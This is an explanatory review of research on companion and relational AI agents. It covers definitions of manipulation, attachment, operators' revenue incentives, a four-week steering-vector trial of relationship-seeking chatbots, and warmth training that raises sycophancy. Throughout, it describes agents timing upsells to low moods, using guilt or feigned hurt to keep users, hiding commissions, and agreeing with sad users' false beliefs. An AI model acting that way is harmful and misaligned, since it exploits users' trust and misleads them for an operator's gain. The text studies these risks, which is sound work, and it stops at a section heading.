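# Manipulation and persuasion by proactive, embodied conversational agents that bond with users

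## What these agents are and when their influence is manipulation

A relational agent is a computer system designed to build and maintain a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. Bickmore and Picard (2005) defined the term this way in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* and built such an agent. Companion apps are commercial products that mainly offer this kind of relationship, with the agent as friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the Chinese companion XiaoIce has more than 660 million users and the American app Replika has 2.5 million, and cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Some of these agents are embodied, meaning they have a voice and an animated figure, or a physical body such as a toy or robot.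 Some are proactive, meaning they start conversations or act without waiting for a request.

An invented but ordinary exchange shows most of this together. On Tuesday evening, a woman tells her companion app that her manager criticised her in front of the whole team and that she has slept badly for a week. At half past ten on Thursday night, the agent messages her, says it has been thinking about her and asks whether the manager has apologised. After ten minutes of sympathetic conversation, it mentions a sleep course that might help, at £9 a month, and shows a button to start tonight, which she presses.

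A good friend might have done much the same. Whether the agent manipulated her depends on things she cannot see, such as who earns money from the course and why the message came late on Thursday.

### From ELIZA to companion apps

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, turned users' typed statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Some users confided in it, although it understood nothing. In the 1990s, experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed that people apply social rules to computers, usually without noticing. According to Bickmore and Picard's account of that work, people like a computer better when it flatters them and cooperate more with one that the experimenters describe as a teammate. In Youngme Moon's 1998 experiment, the most relevant here, a text program told users gradually more personal things about itself. Users gave it more intimate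 information in return and became more likely to buy a product from it.

The effect has limits. In a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, people used over four times as much relational language in a text chat when they believed they were talking to a human rather than a computer. Bickmore and Picard objected that the computer gave hardly any social cues, so the result was weak evidence about agents designed to give them.

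Commercial forerunners appeared at about the same time. The Tamagotchi prompted its owner to care for it, and Sony's robot dog AIBO changed its behaviour over time. Microsoft's Office assistant Clippit started interactions without being asked, and many users came to hate it. Bickmore and Picard compared it to a colleague who barges in while you are working to a deadline, offers useless advice and ignores your annoyance.

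Their own agent, Laura, was an animated exercise adviser that ran on home computers for a month. The study began with 101 people in three groups. The relational group talked daily to a Laura that made small talk, joked, sympathised and referred to earlier conversations. The non-relational group talked to a Laura that did none of this, and the control group had no agent. On day 27 the relational group rated their bond with Laura at 4.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.33 in the non-relational group. At the end, 69 per cent of the relational group chose a sentimental goodbye over a curt one, compared with 35 per cent of the non-relational group.

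However, the two groups exercised equally. Among the least active participants, people with either version of Laura reached their daily thirty minutes on more days in the final week than people without her (5.66 against 3.36). Daily conversation may therefore have helped, but any further effect of friendliness on exercise was too small for a study of this size to detect. This suggests that a stronger bond does not automatically mean more influence.

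Laura's users picked their replies from menus, and her lines came from scripts. Most interviewees found her repetitive at some point in the month. Large language models have removed that obstacle, since they answer free text or speech and compose new replies indefinitely.

### Six features that could add to influence

The agent can send the Thursday message because it remembers Tuesday's conversation. A stored transcript is enough for that, but an agent may also keep a person model, a picture of the user's preferences, routines, moods and weaknesses. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, propose an ambitious person model for agents that support health and daily life. Their "Personal World Model" would predict how someone's state would change under different interventions. If it can predict which reminder will get a patient to take her tablets, it could presumably also predict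 which sentence will get her to buy something. Kuss and Leenes (2020), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a legal analysis of human-sounding voice agents, treat this kind of tailoring to the user as a means of persuasion in addition to the agent's social cues. Memory may also change how the user sees the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a shared private context can make the agent seem like "someone" with whom the user has an irreplaceable connection.

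The claim to have been thinking about her is an example of relationship-seeking behaviour, in which an agent invites a bond through friendly self-disclosure, claimed feelings and signs of personal investment. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that Bickmore and Picard cite, a source's likeability and trustworthiness sway decisions of low personal importance but have little or no effect when the outcome matters a great deal. If that is right, an agent's friendliness could tip a decision about a £9 subscription but would have little or no effect on one about a mortgage. Moon's experiment suggests that relationship-seeking behaviour also has an indirect effect, because users who disclose more add more detail to the person model.

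The agent also took the initiative, since the woman had not asked for advice about sleep. Someone who looks for a sleep course has a question in mind and may compare a few courses, whereas an agent that speaks first chooses the topic and the time. Deciding when to speak is a design problem in itself, and bad timing destroys goodwill, as it did with Clippit.

A body gives an agent channels that text lacks. People convey liking in conversation by staying close, holding eye contact, smiling and nodding, and designers can make animated agents and robots do the same. The benefit probably depends on the task. Bickmore and Picard discuss a review that found video calls better than audio calls only for social tasks, such as getting acquainted or negotiating. Kuss and Leenes add that a convincing human voice can draw on associations from the listener's existing relationships. A robot on the bedside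 table might also have heard that the woman was still awake.

Her button is a small example of the ability to act. Agents can increasingly book, buy and send messages, and each step an agent takes over is one where the user might have reconsidered. Acting for users can also disclose their information to other people. Bickmore and Picard imagined an agent that contacts a user's best friend after a run of setbacks at work and arranges an outing, and they asked which personal information it should share and with whom.

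The purpose of the influence depends on the operator, the company or person who decides what the agent's training and instructions should achieve. Kuss and Leenes follow the persuasion researcher B. J. Fogg, who wrote that "machines do not have intentions" and attributed intent to the people who create, distribute or adopt them. Laura's operators wanted people to go for walks, but an operator could use the same memory, friendly manner and face to sell sleep courses.

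### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and dependency

Persuasion changes a belief or choice by means that the person can notice and weigh. The agent could have persuaded the woman by telling her what the course teaches, how good the evidence for it is and what it costs. Manipulation changes a belief or choice by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgement, often covertly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, makes nearly the same distinction, between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and influence that escapes their scrutiny.

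Coercion leaves a user's judgement intact but removes her acceptable alternatives. The app would be coercing her if it threatened to publish what she had told it in confidence unless she subscribed. Dependency is a user's continued or growing need for the agent without matching enjoyment or benefit. It can develop without anyone manipulating her, but it makes her easier to manipulate later.

Two narrower terms describe particular faults. A deceptive pattern is an interface design that leads users to act against their own interests and for the product's benefit, such as a large button to subscribe and a buried link to cancel. Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter a user. An agent would be sycophantic if it declared the manager a bully on the woman's word alone.

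### Was the Thursday message manipulation?

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) starts with ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement, and finds problems with every account that tries to cover them all.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, of which the target is unaware and could not easily become aware. The woman knows that an app has recommended a course. She does not know about the operator's commission, if there is one, or that the software picked Thursday night because its person model predicted that she would be tired and low. By their definition, the message is manipulative. Radim Belohrad reaches the same conclusion with a simpler test, which is whether the influencer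 projects intentions that differ from the real ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation in chatbot dialogues, includes a similar test, comparing a stated intent to help with a hidden intent to upsell or to retain the user.

Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because they happen in the open. Suppose an agent writes that it would be hurt if a user ignored its advice. Defenders of the view reply that a person who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so if she gives in, she has merely acted on a bad reason. That reply looks weaker for software, because the guilt depends on a hurt that the operator may have no grounds to think is real.

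Another account defines manipulation as exploiting a vulnerability. Kuss and Leenes take from Anne Barnhill the idea that a manipulator makes someone succumb to a weakness, including one that the situation creates. A bad week and a late hour are such weaknesses, and an agent with memory and initiative can wait for them. But a kind friend can do the same, and the agent would have used the same low mood if it had suggested that she ring her sister. Barnhill's other definition separates these cases. It requires influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically against her interest. Whether the agent manipulated her then depends partly on whether the course is any good. That also seems wrong, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people still find something objectionable in manipulating a person for her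 own benefit.

If manipulation must literally bypass reasoning, the agent did not manipulate the woman, because she read the message, thought about it and pressed the button. The encyclopedia points out that this literal test is too strict to catch any of its ten tactics, while a loose test that catches every non-rational influence would condemn dressing up for a date. Moti Gorin's version is more useful. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. One could test a system for this by asking whether its recommendation would have changed if the woman slept perfectly well, or if a better course were free. If the agent would have promoted the course anyway, its advice did not track her reasons, however sensible it sounded.

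Gorin's word "deliberately" and Belohrad's "intentions" are hard to apply to an operator who trains an agent to maximise sales. The operator may never choose a tactic, because training reinforces whichever messages worked. Michael Klenk's account fits this case best. He defines a manipulator as someone who influences others while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them, so it is enough that the operator did not care. But this definition is so broad that a good deal of ordinary advertising would also count as manipulation.

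Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* does not require all the features it lists. The message to the woman was persuasion if she had asked for a reminder on Thursday, the operator earned nothing and the agent described the course fairly. If the operator hid a commission, timed the message to her low mood and would have sold her the course whether or not she needed it, all three accounts point to manipulation.

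### Attachment, and whether software can be its object

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their carers, and later researchers extended it to adults. Attachment has four markers. People try to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), are distressed when separated from it (separation distress), turn to it for comfort when in trouble (safe haven), and get the confidence to explore from it (secure base).

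De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. Replika users keep the app open through the working day, mourn when updates change its personality, and turn to it when lonely. He concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. It includes a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, agree with earlier reviewers that no human-robot tie yet meets the strict criteria. They argue that heavy use is weak evidence of attachment, since even infants do not reliably attach to whoever does most of the routine care. A bond also has to be with one particular partner, and a system that remembers each user's name and history will easily seem like a unique companion. To test for this, they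 propose an experiment that is impossible with living partners, in which researchers duplicate an agent, give the copy the shared history or withhold it, and see which one the person prefers. Something similar happened unintentionally after 2014, when Sony withdrew support for its AIBO robot dogs and owners paid third parties to keep their own dogs working instead of buying newer models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the partner in an attachment must have a mind. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) argues that attachment theory is of limited use for AI because it is based on bonds with conscious human partners. It also draws on research into parasocial bonds, the one-sided ties that people form with celebrities and fictional characters. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, still call the bond an attachment but define it as one-way, differing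 from a bond with a celebrity only in that the user and the AI interact directly. Khan and Blagrove see no barrier in principle to attachment to an AI. Other researchers have argued, criterion by criterion, that believers' relationships with God qualify as attachments, although God also has no physical presence.

This matters less for influence than one might expect. In a looser sense, attachment is wanting to stay close to the agent and feeling distress when parted from it. That requires only two of the four markers, and it is enough for a threat of losing the agent to have some effect on the user. De Freitas also proposes that an agent that appears lonely or hurt can engage the user's wish to look after it, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. This mechanism does not depend on the user's own need for comfort.

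### How the operator earns money

An operator loses a customer when a user feels better, makes friends and closes her account, even though she is better off. How far their interests diverge depends on how the operator makes money. With a flat subscription, the operator earns money for as long as she renews, and extra hours of conversation add to its computing costs, so it is tempted to make cancelling painful. With advertising and sales commissions, the operator earns money from her attention and purchases, which makes a person model valuable for predicting when she is likely to buy. If pay or growth targets depend on time spent, the operator is tempted to prolong every conversation.

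De Freitas argues that consumer companion apps typically make money from engagement and so have an incentive to activate users' caregiving. In his earlier experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness throughout a week of daily use, but the benefit did not accumulate from one session to the next. A product that works this way brings people back even if nobody designed it to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises the possibility that companies might deliberately handicap older companions to push users towards upgrades.

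Bickmore and Picard warned early on that agents which earn trust over time could give marketers a more powerful means of persuasion than passive advertising. They also warned that people who came to rely on these agents to ground their beliefs, values and emotions would be open to manipulation and possibly control. They suggested protecting users by teaching them what such agents can do, but this would not tell the woman whether her agent's operator took a commission.

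An incentive to manipulate users is a reason to look for manipulation, but it does not prove that manipulation occurs. Subscribers who feel cheated may cancel, and an operator can set other goals for its agent. Ding and colleagues reject engagement and dependence as measures of success, and would judge an agent by what its user can understand, decide and do over time.

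## A four-week trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

People choose to install companion apps, so a survey of long-term users cannot show whether the agent made them attached or whether people prone to such attachments sought one out. Researchers have to assign agents at random to separate the two. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with just over 2,000 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The chatbots differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, and only some could remember earlier conversations. They communicated by text, with no voice or body. Participants talked to them on a schedule set by the study, and the chatbots had nothing to sell. The trial therefore examines bonding and, to some extent, memory, but not embodiment or initiative.

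### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the chatbot was with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while it writes. They used this instead of the more obvious method, a written instruction, because they wanted to set friendliness in small steps, like a drug dose, and to prevent participants from changing it by asking.

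A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, h, and the next layer works from that list. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond roughly to traits of the reply, such as formality. Once researchers have a direction v for relationship-seeking, they can replace h with

h + λv

and leave the rest of the model as it was. The multiplier λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the software adds one full copy of the vector, and at λ = −1 it subtracts one, which makes the model cold and formal.

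To find v, the team needed examples of both kinds of behaviour. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, each with a reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. The warm replies contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. After discarding weak cases and splitting longer conversations at each turn, the team had 16,141 examples. An algorithm then adjusted v, but not the model itself, until adding v made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. For each example, it tried to make this quantity small:

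−log σ( dβ · log[π(warm | h + dv) / π(warm | h)] − dβ · log[π(cold | h + dv) / π(cold | h)] )

Here π is the probability the model gives a reply, d is randomly +1 or −1, β (set at 0.1) controls how far the steered model may drift from the original, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose d is +1 and the current v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the large bracket comes to 0.1 × 1.39, or 0.139. The whole quantity is then 0.626, compared with 0.693 for a vector that has no effect. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts v to lower the average of this quantity over all the examples.

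The team did this for Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and chose a vector at layer 31, which gave strong control over friendliness with little loss of coherence. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased linearly with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

Written instructions had a weaker effect than steering and were easier for simulated users to override. One step of λ raised Llama's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, whereas an equivalent step in a prompt's wording moved GPT-4o's score by 0.78 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83. When simulated users asked a prompted model to be less friendly, its score fell by about four points, which cancelled the treatment, while the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point. However, the researchers ran this test at λ = ±1.5, stronger than any setting in the trial, so participants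 may have found the milder settings easier to override.

Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. In benchmark tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and we cannot tell from the trial which of the two qualities they responded to.

### Two trials, five doses

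In the main trial, each participant was randomly assigned a model set to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and talked to it for five to ten minutes a day. Random assignment also determined whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates, and whether the model could read the person's earlier chats. Of those who started, 89 per cent finished. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

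Each trial randomly assigned participants to doses, but participants were not randomly assigned between trials. The comparison between one session and a month of sessions is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between doses within a trial.

Most of the results pool the two warm doses and compare them with the two cold ones. The researchers deliberately made these control chatbots colder than normal, so the differences are probably larger than they would be against an ordinary assistant.

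Kirk and colleagues borrowed their main hypothesis from research on addiction, which separates "liking" (the pleasure something gives) from "wanting" (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in gambling or drug use, someone can pursue a thing more and more while enjoying it less. The trial measured liking by asking people after every session how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. The core measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt when conversations ended.

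### Liking faded and attachment did not

The table shows the average difference between the warm and cold doses, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval or, where the paper doesn't report one, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the dose had no effect.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Interval or p-value |
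|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Engaging | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | p = 0.033 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.47 | p = 0.026 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
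| Friend rather than tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | p < 0.001 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 | p < 0.001 |

Participants enjoyed the warm chatbots more than the cold ones but didn't find them more useful. They rated the warm models 11 points more engaging after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because participants grew slightly bored with the warm models and came to like the cold ones more, at about the same rate.

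Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all the doses, and faster at the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a sign of growing attachment. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, again faster with the warm models, although one would ordinarily expect it to rise as a friendship deepens.

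The team also wanted evidence that did not rely on self-report. At the end of the trial they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Unlike some companion apps, the chatbot did not try to keep people from leaving. After the month, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent after a single session, so the odds were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.02, interval 1.74 to 2.33).

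Goodbyes are the best measure in the study, and they did not differ significantly between the pooled warm and cold doses (p = 0.389). They were most common at a moderately warm dose, but they were also common at the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal system would handle a social ritual. This explanation came after the fact, but it fits with how users felt afterwards. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 per cent liked it less as a result, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other doses. Bickmore and Picard's Laura produced a clearer difference in goodbyes, although her users chose only which kind of goodbye to give.

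Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 across all conditions, while the other markers of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. Warmth raised comfort by only two or three points. People were comfortable confiding in a chatbot that did nothing to encourage it, so an operator does not need a friendly agent to start filling in a person model. However, this measure covers only how comfortable people felt, not what they actually revealed.

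The topic of conversation mattered more than warmth for some outcomes. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones (interval 6.35 to 10.87), three times the effect of a warm model. The gap reached 10 points by the fourth week. Emotional conversations also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in the future by 7.37 points (4.40 to 10.35), but people found them less helpful than political ones.

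### Why a moderate dose had the most effect

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the demand for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, about λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. The team fitted a curve of the form aλ + bλ² + cλ³, with a positive a and typically negative b and c. When λ is small, the first term dominates, so a little warmth increases these measures. As λ approaches 1, the other two terms lower the curve.

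Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or gushes with emotion may remind the user that it is not human. Poor writing at the strongest dose could also have put people off, but the calibration check showed little loss of coherence there. The peak's exact position is less certain than the curve suggests, because the trial used only two doses above zero.

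Commercial models are already close to it. The team had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year (interval 0.69 to 1.20) on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of λ = 0.27. Developers may not have aimed for this, because they commonly train models on users' preferences between replies in short, isolated exchanges, where warmth has the greatest advantage. Ratings collected after a month would favour warmth much less.

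### Memory made little difference

Access to earlier chats had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or on their wellbeing, which is the most surprising result given the previous section's emphasis on memory. With memory, participants rated the chatbot slightly closer to "friend" (+2.98 points, interval 0.47 to 5.50) and AI as a little more conscious (+4.53, p = 0.003). They did notice the memory, since 83.6 per cent of those who had it said that the model was personalised to them, compared with 33 per cent of those without it.

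One possible reason is that when an agent asks how you are in a caring tone, it may seem to know you. People rated the relationship-seeking models as more personalised even when the models had no access to earlier chats.

But the trial tested a narrow kind of memory. The chatbot could read old transcripts of short conversations. It did not build a model of the person, predict moods or choose when to speak, as the agent with the sleep course might have done. The null result is evidence that being remembered does not create a bond by itself, but it provides little evidence about what an operator could do with the stored information.

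### Friend, tool or conscious being

The largest effect in the trial was on how people saw the relationship. Most still thought of the chatbot as a tool, but those who used warm models placed it 14 points closer to a friend. That difference was present after the first week and then remained stable.

The warm models also changed people's beliefs about AI in general. At the end of the month, the researchers asked whether AI seems conscious in conversation, and separately whether it really is conscious, feels emotions, is aware of itself and experiences pleasure and pain. The warm models raised agreement with the first by 11 points and with the second by 5. Agreement with the second kept rising with λ, while most other outcomes peaked at a moderate dose. A single session had no such effect a month later.

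The five-point change is modest, and participants mostly remained sceptical. It matters because some kinds of pressure, such as a message saying that the agent will be hurt if the user leaves, work best on someone who thinks the agent can be hurt. A month of ordinary friendly conversation made that belief a little more common without presenting any argument that users could have noticed and weighed.

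### No benefit to wellbeing

The warm chatbots improved mood immediately after a conversation by 2.89 points more than the cold ones (interval 1.67 to 4.12), but that advantage shrank over the month. The trial found no detectable difference on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a very small average effect, in either direction, among people like the participants.

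Emotional health was slightly lower after emotional conversations than after political ones, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.17). To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the team compared both groups with people who had a single session. Emotional conversations had made no difference, while a month of discussing UK policy seemed to have improved emotional health by 0.16 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.25). This comparison was not randomised, so it is weak evidence that discussing policy improves emotional health.

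Other studies have had mixed results. In the six-week student trial that De Freitas describes, the wellness companion also improved emotional and general wellbeing. He also cites a study in which texting an AI companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, though the human pairs had briefly met first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing, though loneliness could explain both the companionship and the lower wellbeing.

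*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 carried on as usual. Those who gave it up became less lonely (p = 0.028) and had more social interactions each day (p = 0.007), and the difference in social interactions grew over the two weeks. They had been using AI for many purposes, including work, so the result is not specifically about companions.

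That is compatible with the null result in the four-week trial because the two experiments made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that harm comes from AI crowding out healthier activities. In their own trial, warm and cold chatbots took up the same few minutes a day, so any harm from lost time would have affected both groups equally and not shown up as a difference between them. Detecting that harm requires a comparison group that stops using AI or never starts.

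### One extra case in 20

Averages can hide a minority who do badly, so the team also fitted a separate trend to each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot. Both rose for 44.8 per cent of participants and fell for 19.1 per cent. Another 12.7 per cent came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23.4 per cent came to want it more but like it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency forming.

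They express the effect of warmth on this last group as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one extra person to come to harm, or 1 divided by the difference in risk. For warm chatbots against cold ones, the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.32 and a number needed to harm of 20. Together these imply that about 21 per cent of people with a cold chatbot showed the pattern. The arithmetic runs as follows:

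- A risk of 21 per cent is odds of 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266.
- Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351.
- Odds of 0.351 are a risk of 0.351 / 1.351, or 26.0 per cent.
- The difference is 5 percentage points, and 1 / 0.05 is 20.

Emotional conversations produced one extra case for every 28 people, compared with political ones (odds ratio 1.22). The difference was larger, one extra case for every 12 people, when emotional conversations with a warm model were compared with political conversations with a cold one.

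"Harm" is a strong word for this result, because participants could be placed in the dependency group without any damage to their health, work or relationships. They only had to show a rising trend in wanting the chatbot and a falling trend in liking it, however slight, and the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week. About a fifth of people met the criterion with a chatbot designed to be cold and formal, which suggests that it captures a good deal of ordinary boredom and regret. The result does support the narrower claim that friendliness makes it somewhat more common for people to keep wanting a chatbot as they come to like it less.

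Kirk and colleagues are careful about the comparison with addiction, because a stronger dose of a drug normally makes dependence worse, and friendlier chatbots did not. Later reviewers are more doubtful. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes their review, in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies. They accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but find that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

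### People who already have a companion

The trial's participants were a cross-section of UK adults, paid to talk to a chatbot they had not chosen. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 5 per cent had used a product designed for it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who already used such products. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI about their companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot named Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a companion and listen, and it could read the earlier sessions.

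In the first week, people rated Study Bot much as they rated their own companion on most measures, and those who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. In the second week, people grew disappointed, and the gap between the two ratings widened on 16 of 22 measures. It narrowed again from the third week. By the fourth week, people's reported attachment to Study Bot was no longer detectably lower than their attachment to their own companion.

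Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop quickly, even with a generic bot. The questionnaire may instead have mostly measured the users, since people who are used to relating to software in this way would do so with the next chatbot too. Study Bot also did not catch up on every measure. In the final week, people still rated the intensity of the relationship, which included items such as whether the companion was irreplaceable, 0.81 points lower for Study Bot on a seven-point scale, and they expected to miss it less. Khan and Blagrove stress that an attachment must be to one particular partner, and these measures come closest to that requirement.

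The study had no comparison group with a different bot, and only 84 people remained by the last week. The researchers described the dip and recovery by fitting a parabola to very few time points, and their forecast that most ratings would match after two to four more sessions goes beyond their data. When they analysed users' perceptions of their companions jointly, only agency, the impression that the companion can think, plan and act, consistently predicted a bond. Human-likeness was a weaker predictor. This suggests that perceived agency may contribute to bonding, but the finding is a correlation, and users who are already fond of a companion may credit it with more agency.

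In the UK trial, too, much of the bond seemed to come from the users themselves. Heavy users of AI scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who rarely or never used it, and 19.9 points higher on the wish for future companionship. Lonelier people found the chatbot less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether such traits made people respond more to the combination of warmth and emotional conversation in particular, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. These groups reacted more strongly to every version of the chatbot, including the cold ones.

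### Attachment is not yet influence

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) lists relationship-seeking, deception and persuasion as the three core capabilities by which AI influences people. The four-week trial supports that only in part. It shows that a friendly manner changes how people feel about a chatbot, what they believe about AI and whether they expect to want more of it, the last of which is worth money to a company that sells companionship. But the published results offer little evidence on whether people do what a friendly chatbot suggests, beyond the small rise in reliance, a measure that combines acting on its advice with using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it.

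It is also unclear how far even these effects carry over to current products. Llama-3.1-70B was well behind the best models at the time of the trial. A more capable companion might stay appealing for longer, or be better at the kind of understanding that participants found less of as the weeks went by.

Kirk and colleagues did collect data on influence, but they reserved the results for a separate paper. Every week the chatbot discussed a moral dilemma with participants, and talked with them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity and about whether they would continue with the study.

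## Warm chatbots and false beliefs

In the four-week trial, friendly chatbots made people slightly more likely to think that AI is conscious. Friendliness might also change what people believe about medicine, politics or their own quarrels in two ways. First, training an agent to be warm may make it less accurate. If the woman with the difficult manager tells her companion app that wine at bedtime helps her sleep more soundly, the app may agree, even though alcohol generally disrupts sleep. Second, even if the app is as accurate as any other, she may believe whatever it tells her, true or false, because she trusts it like a friend.

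Experiments have shown that warmth can make a chatbot less accurate. There is much less evidence that bonding with a chatbot makes users more credulous, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. Four of the models were open-weight, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, nine months after the first preprint.

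The team sampled 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations donated by users, then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The instructions, reproduced in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal "we", and to leave every fact unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies until it tended to write in the same way. Warmth hardly rose after two passes through the data.

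The researchers asked the original and warmth-trained versions of each model 1,625 questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

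### When the user is sad or mistaken

People rarely phrase what they say to a companion as exam questions, so the researchers added a personal remark to each question. When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no detectable difference. When the user deferred to the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

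In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Each model answered every question with and without the false belief, so questions it got wrong both times cancelled out, leaving only the errors the user's remark had caused. All the models did worse when the user was mistaken, but the warm ones now had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. When the user also made an emotional remark, the gap rose only slightly, to 12.1 points. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original corrects the mistake.

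These results are a concern for companion apps, because people turn to these apps when unhappy and share their beliefs with them. However, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that conversations combining distress, a factual question and a false belief may be fairly rare.

### Was warmth to blame?

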